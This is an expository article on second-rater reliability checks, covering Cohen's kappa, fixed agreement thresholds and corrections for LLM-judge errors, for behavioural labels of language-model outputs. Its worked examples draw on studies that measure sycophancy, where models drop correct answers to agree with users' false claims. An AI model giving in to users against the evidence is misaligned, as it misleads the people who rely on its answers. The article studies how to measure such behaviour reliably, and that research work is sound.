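# Second-rater reliability checks for behavioural labels of language-model outputs

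## Behavioural labels and what a second rater can show

In studies of how language models behave, a second-rater reliability check tests how far the results depend on who labelled the responses. One rater sorts a model's responses into categories. A second person or model then labels some of the same responses under the same written rules, and the researchers compare the two sets of labels. The method came from psychology, medicine and the analysis of media content, and its best-known statistic, Cohen's kappa, dates from 1960.

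A behavioural label names what a response does, such as refusing a request, giving in to the user or deceiving them. Much recent labelling work concerns giving in, which researchers call sycophancy. Roughly, this means that the model sides with the user against the evidence, but definitions vary a good deal between studies.

### From labels to rates

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, use the narrow label "answer sycophancy" for cases where a model's final answer changes to match a wrong answer that the user has asserted. They asked five models questions about images, kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without user pressure, and then added the pressure. The rate is the share of eligible responses that received the label. When the user flatly stated the wrong answer along with the question, the rate was 78.88% for GPT-5.4-Mini and 30.84%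 for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview.

In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) set a more demanding rule with three conditions. The user must give a cue, such as a belief or a hope for praise; the response must move towards it; and the move must make the response less honest or rigorous, for instance by leaving out a correction it ought to have contained. In one of their invented examples, a user complains that an advisor is overreacting and says a paper's introduction is already clear enough for a top conference. The label applies to a reply that the advisor is probably too cautious, but not to one that praises the introduction and still recommends another look.

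A study can also use the same label for different rules. In *SyPS* (2026), the yes-or-no sycophancy label means agreeing with a loaded statement in one task, endorsing the user's framing of an open question in another, and taking the user's side in a moral dispute in the last. Readers need to know which rule was used to interpret a reported rate.

Most papers compare rates across models or prompts, and the comparison is usually the finding. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) report that Llama-3.1-8B followed the user 26.8 percentage points more often when the user's objection named a specific answer. In that experiment, a second language model, called an LLM judge, graded the free-form replies, so the finding depends on its grades.

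### Why one rater is not enough

A label depends on the response, the written rule, and the rater's habits, such as how strict they are, what they count as a concession, and how they treat a reply that hedges. With only one rater, readers can't use the labels to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the rater's habits. A 40% rate of giving in could reflect a rule that anyone would apply the same way, or one person's idea of what giving in looks like.

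Islam and colleagues show how large the difference between raters can get. Three LLM judges used identical instructions to label whether the model's reasoning conceded ground to the user in the same responses. For GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview gave a rate of 70.1%, while the other two judges averaged 42.5%. For Claude-Sonnet-4.6, Gemini's rate was the lower one, at 31.1% against 46.0%. The choice of judge therefore changed which model ranked as more sycophantic. A study using only Gemini would have put GPT-5.4-Mini 39 points higher, while the other two judges' average was slightly higher for Claude-Sonnet-4.6.

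A second rater holds the responses and the rule fixed and changes the person. If most labels stay the same, the written rule is probably doing most of the work. (Probably, because two raters can share a habit that the rule never mentions, especially if they wrote the rule together.)

A second rater can also show where a labelling scheme is unreliable. In Islam and colleagues' study, three human annotators agreed closely on whether a model's reasoning had given in (kappa 0.84 to 0.91), but far less on which of five categories described where in the reasoning the trouble began (0.35 to 0.46). A kappa applies only to the label and annotators it was measured on, so a high figure for one label is not evidence that another is reliable. Gupta and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.63 on complete replies but 0.14 on replies cut off by a length limit. The second figure is rough because there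 were only ten truncated replies, but the team reasonably concluded that a reply that stops halfway has no clear label, and dropped the truncated replies from the validation.

### Cohen's kappa, step by step

In a running example with invented counts, two raters read 200 randomly drawn responses and mark each one yes if the model gives in to a false claim and no otherwise.

| | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no | Total |
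|---|---|---|---|
| **First rater: yes** | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| **First rater: no** | 6 | 176 | 182 |
| **Total** | 18 | 182 | 200 |

Raw agreement is the share of responses on which the two labels match. The matches sit on the diagonal, 12 shared yeses and 176 shared noes:

$$p_o = \frac{12 + 176}{200} = 0.94$$

High agreement alone doesn't show that two raters can recognise a behaviour, because raters who both say no nearly all the time will match on most responses either way. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the extreme case of two graders who pass every piece of work, which makes them useless even though they agree on 100% of it.

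Chance agreement puts a number on this problem. It is the agreement to expect if each rater kept their own share of yeses and noes but handed them out without regard to the responses. The shares come from the totals at the edges of the table. Each rater said yes to 18 responses out of 200, or 0.09, and no to the other 0.91. Under random handing-out, both would say yes to a given response with probability 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081, and both would say no with probability 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.8281. Together:

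$$p_e = 0.0081 + 0.8281 = 0.8362$$

The figure is a baseline calculated entirely from how often each rater used each label. Using it doesn't require assuming that the raters really guessed.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, is the agreement achieved above that baseline, divided by the most that anyone could achieve above it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.94 - 0.8362}{1 - 0.8362} = \frac{0.1038}{0.1638} \approx 0.63$$

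The same calculation may be easier to follow in numbers of responses. At the baseline rate, the raters would match on about 167 of the 200 responses. They matched on 188, about 21 more. Complete agreement would have added about 33, so kappa is 21 divided by 33, a little under two thirds. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means agreement no better than the baseline, and a negative value means the raters matched less often than the baseline.

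Kappa compresses the table into one number, and two further figures recover some of what it hides. Positive agreement is agreement on the "yes" label alone. The raters gave out 36 yeses between them, 18 each, and 24 of those landed on a response that the other rater also marked yes:

$$\text{positive agreement} = \frac{2 \times 12}{18 + 18} = \frac{24}{36} \approx 0.67$$

Negative agreement is the same calculation for "no":

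$$\text{negative agreement} = \frac{2 \times 176}{182 + 182} = \frac{352}{364} \approx 0.97$$

So the 94% comes mostly from responses where both raters said the model did not give in. When one rater says that it did, the other agrees two times in three. Matching rates are also weak evidence that the raters labelled individual responses the same way. Both raters found that the model gave in 9% of the time, so a paper would report the same rate whichever of them had done the labelling, but a third of the responses each rater counted were not counted by the other.

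The same raw agreement can give different kappas. Two of the annotators in Islam and colleagues' study agreed on 94.5% of 200 responses, almost the same rate as in the example, but their kappa was 0.87. That kappa implies a chance agreement of only about 0.58, which is lower than in the example because sycophantic answers were far more common in their sample.

### Reliable and wrong

A second rater directly tests whether raters applying the rule reach the same labels (reliability), but not whether the labels capture the behaviour they name (validity). James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, that crude or biased guidelines can by themselves produce high agreement.

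Suppose a user insists that an obscure treaty dates from 1871, the true year is 1874, and the model agrees with the user. Two raters look up the treaty, see that the claim is false, and both mark the response as giving in. But the model may have had no information about the treaty. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) defines sycophancy in the strict sense as agreement with a claim that the model knows to be false, and notes that agreement on an unknown fact may be ignorance. If the model didn't know the date and the study uses the strict sense, both raters are wrong even though they agree, and a third would very likely make the same mistake, because the transcript doesn't show whether the model knew the date. To address this, the paper keeps only facts that a model judges correctly. Islam and colleagues use a similar rule, which requires a model to first answer correctly without pressure.

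The error can also come from a rule that is too simple. Li and colleagues wrote 48 test conversations and designed ten of them so that the response moves towards the user without any loss of rigour, for example by comforting someone while remaining frank. Two raters given only the question "does the response side with the user?" might agree on yes for all ten, and all ten answers would be wrong by Li and colleagues' definition.

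Even perfect labels can support a false conclusion if the conditions being compared differ in more than one way. SycEval, an earlier benchmark, reported that models give in more often when the user objects before the model answers than when the user objects afterwards. Gupta and colleagues noticed that, at the two mildest levels of pressure, only the early objections named a particular answer. They added late objections that also named one, and with naming held equal, the timing effect reversed in three of five tests. In their multiple-choice tests, software identified the chosen letter by exact match, so the labels didn't depend on a rater's judgement, but the original comparison would still have been misleading with labels this repeatable.

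Low agreement is hard to interpret because its meaning depends on whether a response has one right label. If it does, two raters who disagree about it cannot both be correct, so widespread disagreement limits how valid the labels can be. James points out that some responses may be ambiguous, in which case the disagreement reflects a real property of the material. People disagree about how to run these checks in large part because they disagree about whether behavioural labels have right answers.

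### Three comparisons that papers run together

"We validated our labels (κ = 0.63)" could refer to any of three measurements.

Having two or more people label the same responses independently tests whether they interpret the written rule the same way. In Islam and colleagues, the three annotators, all co-authors, labelled responses for answer sycophancy. Each pair of annotators agreed on 93.5% to 94.5% of responses, with kappas of 0.86 and 0.87.

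Comparing a human rater with an LLM judge tests whether the model can stand in for people on the thousands of responses that nobody will read. High agreement with one person is not enough, since the judge may have matched that person's own interpretation of the rule. It helps to also report how well humans agree with each other. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) does this clearly by separately measuring agreement between two annotators and between each annotator and the judge.

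Many papers instead compare the judge with the majority vote of the humans. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), the judge matched the majority of three annotators on 81.5% of responses, while the annotators matched one another on only 75.2%. A majority vote smooths out individual slips, so it is easier to match than any single annotator, and the higher figure does not show that the judge is a better rater than the people. Gupta and colleagues make the same comparison, with a kappa of 0.70 between judge and majority and 0.63 between annotators. They also left out three responses on which the annotators had split evenly, which were presumably among the hardest. Comparing the judge with individual annotators is fairer. Islam and colleagues do this and report human–judge kappas of 0.90 to 0.93, although their "judge" is itself the vote of a panel of models.

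To compare **a rater with their own earlier labels**, researchers have the same person relabel the same responses after a gap, or run the same judge twice. This measures how consistent the rater is, but it cannot separate the rule from the rater's habits, because the habits are present both times. Someone who misreads the rule the same way both times will score 1. This danger is greatest with models, which James reports are often more consistent with themselves than people are and can still reproduce systematic biases. Poor self-agreement is more informative, because a second rater is unlikely to agree closely with labels that the first rater cannot reproduce.

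The figure of 0.63 in the sentence above is deliberate. It matches the kappa in the running example and the kappas in two papers that measure different kinds of agreement. Gupta and colleagues report it as the average kappa between humans, and *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* reports it as the kappa between the judge and the human majority.

### Related coefficients

Readers will meet several relatives of kappa:

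- **Scott's pi** is like Cohen's kappa, but takes chance agreement from both raters' labels pooled together.
- **Fleiss' kappa** extends Scott's pi to three or more raters.
- **Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement, takes any number of raters, and copes with missing labels and with ordered or numerical scales.
- **Weighted kappa** gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale, such as "mild" against "moderate".

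James equates alpha with Cohen's kappa when two raters label everything. Strictly, alpha is closer to Scott's pi, because both pool the two raters' labels to estimate chance agreement. The difference doesn't matter in the running example, where each rater said yes 18 times and all the unweighted coefficients come to 0.63.

### The choices, and three views of them

Researchers who accept all of this still disagree about what the check is for. Some want a kappa gate, a rule fixed in advance that a label enters the main analysis only if agreement reaches a stated value. Others would rather estimate how often the first rater errs in each direction and correct the reported rate. A third group thinks disagreement over a response is often informative and wants to keep every rater's label. In the running example, the first group would ask whether 0.63 meets the threshold, the second how much to correct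 the 9%, and the third what the twelve disputed responses have in common.

Those aims pull the design in different directions:

- **Who relabels, and what may they see?** A gate needs a comparable rater working independently. Correction needs one whose labels deserve more trust than the first rater's. Keeping disagreement calls for raters who differ from each other.
- **When do researchers compute agreement?** Raters often discuss their differences and settle on a final label. A gate applied after that discussion tests very little, and anyone who wants to study disagreement needs the labels from before it. For correction, the settled labels may be the useful ones.
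- **Which statistic?** A gate needs a single coefficient. Correction needs separate error rates for "yes" and "no".
- **Which responses, and how many?** A random draw of 200 yielded only 24 responses that either rater marked yes, which is thin material for any of the three purposes.
- **How wide is the interval?** Several responses to one prompt carry less information than the same number of unrelated responses, whatever the check is for.
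- **What if kappa is undefined?** This happens when both raters use only one label, and the same one. A gate then has nothing to compare with its threshold, while the raw counts remain available to everyone.

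## The case for a fixed agreement threshold

Supporters of a kappa gate argue that behavioural labels, like temperature readings, should count as data only if other people looking at the same thing would record the same value. On this view, if a second rater often fails to reproduce a label, the researchers don't yet have the measurement they meant to analyse. They should repair the labelling rule or leave the label out, rather than just report the poor kappa as a limitation.

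Fixing the threshold in advance matters because teams have an incentive to excuse low agreement. By the time most teams compute kappa, they have paid for the labels and have often seen the results. If kappa is low, they may argue that it behaves badly when a behaviour is rare, that the second rater was unusually strict, or that 0.55 is close enough to 0.60. Such explanations are sometimes true, which makes them hard to reject. A team that considers them only after a low kappa will probably judge them generously, and few teams look for reasons to distrust a high one. Teams can still make excuses after announcing a threshold, but readers can then see that they have departed from their plan.

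Some decisions are easy with a fixed threshold. In Islam and colleagues' study, a threshold of 0.60 would keep the label for whether a model's reasoning gave in and exclude the one for where the trouble began, and few people would object. Decisions are harder when agreement is close to the threshold, and then it matters a good deal who chose the number and why.

### Where the usual bars come from

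The most familiar scale comes from the statisticians Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They attached a word to each range of kappa:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's description |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch wanted consistent wording for an example about neurologists diagnosing multiple sclerosis, and they acknowledged that the divisions between their agreement bands were arbitrary. No calculation connects 0.61, the lower bound of "substantial", to a tolerable rate of error, and they did not propose discarding data below it. Researchers who use "substantial" as a pass mark have added that rule themselves.

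Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis is the usual source for the stricter thresholds for relying on data. He described 0.80 as the customary requirement for his coefficient, alpha, and 0.667 as the lowest value that could support even tentative conclusions. He also wanted the standard to be higher when a wrong conclusion would have more serious consequences, but papers that cite him for the two numbers often leave that part out.

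In the running example, kappa and alpha are both 0.63. Landis and Koch call this value "substantial" agreement, but it is below Krippendorff's lowest limit.

In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) used Krippendorff's thresholds to decide which model configurations to analyse further. They asked 46 configurations to name the main need expressed in each of 150 synthetic interviews with refugees, then compared the answers with labels that human coders had assigned and a lead researcher had settled. They classed an alpha of at least 0.80 as reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 as tentative and anything lower as unreliable. Only the 32 configurations that reached 0.80 went on to a closer analysis of their errors.

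That closer analysis shows that models can pass the threshold and still differ in how serious their mistakes are. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini both passed comfortably, with alphas of 0.899 and 0.876. But GPT-5.4 named a need that was absent from the interview in 0.2% of its answers, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 3.6%. Most of the other mistakes by both models were milder, because the model chose a need that the speaker stressed, though not the main one. An aid agency would care about the difference, but alpha for unordered categories counts both kinds of mistake the same. Krippendorff's advice to consider the consequences of error applies here, since the right threshold depends on which disagreements do the most harm.

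### A preregistered gate at 0.60

An agreement threshold has most force when researchers preregister it, publicly filing their hypotheses and analysis plan before the main data exist. Cochran (2026) did this in *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases*, which tested whether adding page summaries and a search tool to a 709-page wiki would make an AI agent's answers cheaper without making them worse. GPT-5 graded each of the agent's 960 answers from 0 to 2 on correctness, completeness, citations and concision. Cochran graded 144 of them without knowing which version of the wiki the agent had used. If kappa between the two graders fell below 0.60, the registered rule required revising the grading rules or the judge and regrading every answer.

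The weighted kappa pooled across the criteria was 0.23, and no single criterion reached 0.60:

| Criterion | Weighted kappa | AC1 | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.30 | 0.83 | 85% |
| Completeness | 0.56 | 0.77 | 81% |
| Citations | 0.10 | 0.44 | 56% |
| Concision | 0.13 | 0.32 | 49% |
| Pooled | 0.23 | 0.60 | 68% |

(AC1 is an alternative coefficient that suffers less when most labels are the same.)

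Cochran did not regrade the answers. The paper reports the failure in its abstract, calls it a material limitation, and bases the claim about quality on sensitivity analyses, which repeat the comparison with particular criteria, conditions or graders. Cochran gives three reasons for not regrading. First, both raters gave most answers high marks for correctness and completeness, which lowers kappa even when the raters mostly agree. Second, the grading rules for citations and concision were too vague. GPT-5 treated thoroughness as padding and required the cited page to support the exact claim, while Cochran accepted thorough answers to the question and links that led to a real page. Third, the judge was not told which wiki produced an answer, so regrading supposedly could not change the one comparison that looked fragile, on correctness and completeness.

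The first reason is fair. The second supports regrading, because the registered remedy was meant to fix vague rules, and Cochran says how to tighten them. The third is weaker than it seems, because blinding only stops a judge from knowingly favouring one version. The two versions' answers differed in padding and citations, the features that the raters graded differently, so a clearer rule could easily have changed one version's scores more than the other's.

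This matters because the main result depends on correctness and completeness. The reorganised wiki scored only 0.01 higher for overall quality on an eight-point scale. It lost 0.09 on correctness and 0.08 on completeness, and gained 0.05 on citations and 0.14 on concision. On correctness and completeness combined, it scored 0.18 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.33 lower. That loss is within the 0.5 margin Cochran had registered for the full scale, but the interval extends past 0.25, the proportionate margin for half the criteria.

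Cochran's own grades give the original claim some independent support. They put the reorganised wiki 0.05 ahead overall, but with only 144 answers the interval runs from 0.34 behind to 0.40 ahead, and a study's author is not an ideal check on its judge. Total quality seems not to have fallen much, though the answers probably became slightly less correct and complete. The savings of 30% to 58% come from billing records, so the failed gate does not affect them.

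The threshold therefore kept Cochran from presenting the grades as validated and made the paper's conclusion more careful, but it did not lead to better labels.

### A gate that checked the wrong field

In the second case, the researchers' agreement check showed a pass, and they kept using a label that had failed. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far the models tested in published research trail the best models available at the time, which required identifying each paper's "primary model". The two authors independently coded a sample of papers and calculated most of the kappas on the 177 that both considered eligible. Their protocol required a kappa of at least 0.80 on factual fields, such as primary model, and 0.75 on interpretive fields. If any field fell short, they had to stop, revise the scheme and validate it again.

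The raters chose the same primary model for 72.3% of the papers, giving a kappa of 0.681. However, the gate returned 0.896 when they ran it, which gave them no reason to stop.

The higher figure came from a calculation they now list as "Model named (y/n)". It merged the two coders' choices with lists of models that three AI systems had extracted from the paper, then replaced both coders' choices with the most capable model on the merged list. If one coder had written GPT-4 and the other GPT-3.5, both entries would then show the same model and count as agreement. The coders thus agreed automatically on all 158 papers where both had named a model. They could disagree only when one of them left the field blank, which happened for 14 papers. Both left it blank for the other five.

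The kappa of 0.896 is misleading even as a measure of agreement on whether a paper names a model. The coders agreed on 163 of 177 papers (92%), but in nearly all of those cases both said yes. For a yes-or-no label, those counts give a kappa of only 0.37 to 0.39, depending on which coder left the blanks. The substitution created the matches, and the reported value appears to come from then counting each model name as its own category, which lowers chance agreement to about 0.24 and so raises kappa.

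Gringras and Salahshoor disclose all of this. They replaced the coders' judgement with a mechanical rule that picks the model in each paper's list with the highest score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. They could not repeat the two-coder check on the new rule because each coder had recorded only one model per paper, not a list. The rule gives consistent answers when applied to lists from different AI systems, with kappas of about 0.88 to 0.92. Its agreement with the settled human choices is lower, with a kappa of 0.627, partly because the humans had followed a different definition.

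The effect on the findings is moderate. In the human-coded sample, the median paper trailed the best available model by 12.63 index points with the settled human choices and by 9.75 with the mechanical rule, though the sets of papers differ slightly. The literature lags behind the frontier either way, but the size of the lag depends on a field that fell short of its agreement threshold.

Another field, the task that each paper studied, failed more visibly, with a kappa of 0.692 across twelve categories against a floor of 0.75. The researchers merged two pairs of categories, such as code generation with code analysis, and kappa rose to 0.755. The merged categories may well be sensible, but the new kappa was calculated on the same 206 papers that had revealed the problem, so nobody knows whether the new scheme would pass on other papers.

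### How often a gate gives the right answer

Kappa is estimated from a limited number of responses, so a gate will sometimes pass a poor label or reject a good one. The standard error, about 0.10 in the running example, is the typical distance between the estimate and the kappa that the same raters would reach over an unlimited supply of similar responses.

If estimates scatter around the true value in a bell curve, the chance of passing a bar of 0.60 is

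$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\kappa_{\text{true}} - 0.60}{\text{SE}}\right)$$

where SE is the standard error and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. With a standard error of 0.10, a label with a true kappa of 0.50 is one standard error below the bar and passes about 16% of the time. At 0.60 it passes half the time, and at 0.70 about 84%.

A stricter rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval to reach the threshold. With a one-sided 95% bound, researchers subtract 1.645 standard errors from the estimate before comparing it with the threshold, so the estimate has to be at least about 0.76. This protects well against poor labels but rejects many good ones. A label with a true kappa of 0.80 passes only about 64% of the time.

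| True kappa | Estimate clears 0.60 (SE 0.10) | Lower bound clears 0.60 (SE 0.10) | Estimate clears 0.60 (SE 0.05) | Lower bound clears 0.60 (SE 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 16% | under 1% | 2% | under 1% |
| 0.60 | 50% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.70 | 84% | 26% | 98% | 64% |
| 0.80 | 98% | 64% | over 99% | 99% |

These figures are approximate because the standard error changes somewhat with kappa. The last two columns show the effect of a larger sample. Halving the standard error takes roughly four times as many responses, but it makes the strict version of the gate far more usable.

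A label that passes narrowly can easily fail on a small change in the ratings. The running example has a kappa of 0.63, which passes a threshold of 0.60. If the second rater had marked just one of the twelve shared yeses as no, kappa would have been 0.59 and the label would have failed. The lower bound on its kappa is about 0.47, so it fails the stricter test either way. Two of the interpretive fields in *Frontier Lag* passed their threshold of 0.75 with values of 0.760 and 0.767. With 177 papers, the standard error is probably around 0.05, so either field could easily have failed if the ratings were repeated.

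Requiring every label to pass is also a problem in studies with many labels. If eight independent labels each have an 84% chance of passing, all eight will pass only about 25% of the time (0.84^8). The real figure is likely to be higher, because the same two people usually apply all eight labels to the same responses, so the results tend to be correlated. Still, a rule that halts the whole study when any label fails will halt many studies whose labels are all good. In *Frontier Lag*, four of the six registered fields met their floors at the first attempt, and the protocol required a stop if any field failed. It makes more sense to apply the gate to each label separately, so that a failure affects only the conclusions that use that label.

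Repeated attempts make an unreliable label more likely to pass. A label with a true kappa of 0.50 has a 16% chance of passing one check. If a team keeps drawing new samples until the label passes, the chance of success within four attempts is about 50%, even if the rule never improves.

### What to fix in advance

"We will require κ ≥ 0.60" leaves enough open for the same labels to pass or fail.

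The rule needs to specify the coefficient fully, including any weights and any pooling across labels. Cochran's rule, as given in the paper's methods section, names Cohen's kappa but doesn't specify weights or pooling. This didn't affect the result, because every version of kappa in the paper falls below the threshold. But the pooled AC1 is 0.60, exactly the registered threshold, so switching coefficients after seeing the result would have turned a clear failure into a borderline pass. Cochran correctly reports AC1 as supporting evidence and still calls the gate failed. A team that expects a rare behaviour can choose a different coefficient beforehand.

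*Frontier Lag* shows why researchers should also specify the field by naming its column in the data file and the code that reads it. An easy precaution is to run that code on a small invented file in which the two coders disagree about most entries. The faulty calculation would have reported near-perfect agreement there, and the authors would have noticed the error before any real result depended on it.

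The plan should then say which responses count, including how to treat missing labels. Gringras and Salahshoor set a separate threshold for their AI extractors, requiring three systems to agree exactly on at least 80% of papers. The systems agreed on the subject area of 87.8% of the papers for which all three gave an answer. If a missing answer counts as a disagreement, the figure falls to 76.7%, below the threshold. Either convention is defensible if the researchers choose it before they see both figures.

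Sampling matters even more when a team uses an agreement threshold to decide whether one rater is enough for the remaining work. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,270 harmful prompts for testing Arabic language models, and human reviewers checked the prompts' intent and category. These are labels for prompts rather than responses, but the problem is the same. In AraSafe, one of its source datasets, two annotators labelled each of 12,141 prompts. A team that cannot label everything twice might have two people label the first 500 prompts, then let one continue alone if their kappa is high enough. This avoids a lot of labelling, but the result applies only to prompts like those 500. SalamahBench draws on sources as different as online toxic language and requests about weapons, so if the first 500 came mostly from one source, high agreement on them would be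 little evidence about the rest. Drawing the 500 at random from the whole collection is safer. Having a second person label an occasional later prompt also helps, because someone working alone can gradually drift from the rule.

Researchers also have to choose whether the point estimate of agreement or its lower confidence bound must meet the threshold. The lower bound suits a label that the main conclusion depends on, if the sample is large enough to give a good label a fair chance of passing. The point estimate is an easier test to pass, but labels near the threshold will pass or fail largely by luck.

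Then there is the consequence of failure:

- **Revise and relabel.** The team rewrites the rule and tests it on fresh responses, because the raters have already seen the old ones and may have discussed them. The plan should limit the number of attempts.
- **Demote to exploratory.** The team still reports the results that use the label, but bases no main conclusion on them.
- **Drop the label.** This suits a label that the study can do without, or one that has failed its last attempt.

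Both preregistered studies had chosen revision, but neither carried it out as registered, largely because of timing. Cochran's check used answers from the finished main run, so following the rule meant regrading all 960. Gringras and Salahshoor should have revalidated their scheme before the main extraction but discovered the problem afterwards. A team that runs the gate on a pilot batch has fewer answers to regrade if it revises its rules, so it is more likely to follow through. It also helps to register a fallback, such as demotion if the budget does not allow relabelling, so that the team does not have to improvise under pressure.

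The easiest way to raise agreement is often to make a category broader or cruder, but kappa does not measure the distinctions lost in the revision. Gringras and Salahshoor raised agreement by merging code generation with code analysis, which removed a distinction they had originally wanted. A team studying deception could likewise switch to counting false statements, which raters can agree on more easily, and end up measuring something other than deception.

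### Whether an arbitrary bar is worth having

The obvious objection to a fixed threshold is that nobody can justify the number. A kappa of 0.681 failed in *Frontier Lag*, but it would have passed Cochran's threshold and would have put one of Marston and colleagues' models in the tentative group. Label quality does not change abruptly between a kappa of 0.59 and one of 0.61, yet a threshold reduces a continuous quantity, measured with error, to a pass or a fail.

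Defenders of fixed thresholds can concede most of this and still argue that readers can check a threshold announced in advance, even if another number would have served as well. For example, Cochran registered a threshold of 0.60, got 0.23 and did not regrade. The gap between 0.681 and 0.896 is a serious error, though not a scandal, and it counts as an error only because a written protocol required 0.80 on a named field. Without the protocol, 0.681 would have been reported in an appendix as another kappa showing "substantial agreement".

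A published cutoff also lets readers quickly catch small errors. Marston and colleagues place one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their tentative group with an alpha of 0.651, and one version of Gemma 4 in their unreliable group with an alpha of 0.664. Both values fall below the paper's cutoff of 0.67, so both versions belong in the unreliable group. The error has little practical importance, but readers could not have found it if the paper had sorted the models by overall impression.

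The reply justifies having a threshold but gives little reason to choose any particular one. Checking that a team kept to 0.60 doesn't establish that labels at 0.60 are good enough for the conclusion they support. Cochran did make that kind of argument for the 0.5-point margin in the same study, which was the largest loss of quality Cochran would accept in exchange for lower costs. The paper's methods section gives no such argument for the kappa of 0.60. To justify 0.60, a researcher would need to know how far a given amount of disagreement could change the reported rate, which can't be determined from kappa alone.

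## The case for measuring label error or keeping disagreement

Critics of the kappa gate disagree with each other as much as with its defenders. Some critics want to correct reported rates because label errors distort them.

### What label errors do to a rate

Two numbers describe a rater's errors on a yes-or-no label. Sensitivity is the share of responses with the behaviour that the rater marks yes. Specificity is the share of responses without it that the rater marks no. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, starts from the standard formula for the rate p that such a rater will report when the true rate is θ:

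$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \theta) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

The first term covers the real cases that the rater catches, and the second covers false alarms.

Suppose an LLM judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, and two models truly give in to false claims in 4% and 12% of responses. The reported rates are

$$0.04 \times 0.80 + 0.96 \times 0.03 = 0.0608$$

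$$0.12 \times 0.80 + 0.88 \times 0.03 = 0.1224$$

or 6.1% and 12.2%. Both are too high even though the judge misses a fifth of the real cases, because so many responses lack the behaviour that 3% of them outnumber the misses. The gap between the models shrinks from 8 points to 6.2. Whenever the judge makes errors at the same rates for both models, the reported gap equals the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.77 here. Statisticians call this multiplier Youden's J.

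Judge errors are more dangerous when their rates differ between models. Suppose both models truly give in 4% of the time, but the judge's specificity drops to 0.94 for one of them, perhaps because its friendly tone looks like giving in. The reported rates are then 6.1% and 9.0%, a difference of 2.9 points even though the true rates are equal.

A team can't tell from a pooled kappa which of these situations it is in. The table below assumes equal numbers of responses from each model and compares the judge's labels with reference labels that are always right, which is the most favourable check possible.

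| Situation | True rates | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rates | Pooled kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gap, equal errors | 4%, 12% | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.97, 0.97 | 6.1%, 12.2% | 0.72 |
| No gap, judge says yes more readily to one model | 8%, 8% | 0.70, 0.90 | 0.9948, 0.9452 | 6.1%, 12.2% | 0.72 |
| No gap, more false alarms for one model | 4%, 4% | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.97, 0.94 | 6.1%, 9.0% | 0.53 |
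| No gap, equal errors | 4%, 4% | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.955, 0.955 | 7.5%, 7.5% | 0.53 |

The top two rows have the same reported rates and the same kappa, and both would pass a gate at 0.60, but the true gap between the models is 8 points in one row and zero in the other. The pooled kappa combines the judge's errors without separating them by model. Computing a kappa for each model doesn't reliably show whether the judge is less accurate on one of them, because kappa also depends on how common the behaviour is. In the top row, the separate kappas are 0.62 and 0.76, although the judge is equally accurate on both models.

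### When disagreement has a pattern

In the running example, the two raters could disagree about which of two models shows the behaviour more often, and kappa would still be 0.63. Suppose 100 of the 200 responses came from model A and 100 from model B, with six of the twelve shared yeses in each half. If the first rater's six extra yeses all fell on A and the second rater's all fell on B, the first rater would report 12% for A and 6% for B, and the second would report the reverse.

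Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, made the general point with a simulation from computational linguistics, where researchers use human labels to train classifiers. They generated 3,000 items with known correct labels, corrupted the labels to imitate a coder's mistakes, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. They scored the network on the remaining 1,000 twice, once against the corrupted labels, which are all a real project would have, and once against the correct ones.

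When the mistakes were random, they had little effect on the network, which was more accurate than the usual test suggested, even at low kappas. When the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned to do the same, and the usual test counted the repeated mistakes as correct. Scores were inflated only below a kappa of about 0.55 when the features predicted the true labels very strongly, but inflation could begin above 0.80 when they predicted them weakly.

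The warning about patterns applies to reported rates, but the tolerance for random error doesn't, since purely random errors were enough to shrink the 8-point gap above. Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two coders disagree and testing whether one coder's label predicts the other's. That test is useless for a yes-or-no label, because every disagreement pairs a yes with a no. Counting which rater said yes in each disagreement, split by model or condition, would reveal such patterns instead, including the reversal in the running example.

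### Correcting the reported rate

A team that knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for LLM judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives its statistical behaviour. In the example, it corrects 6.08% back to 4% and 12.24% back to 12%.

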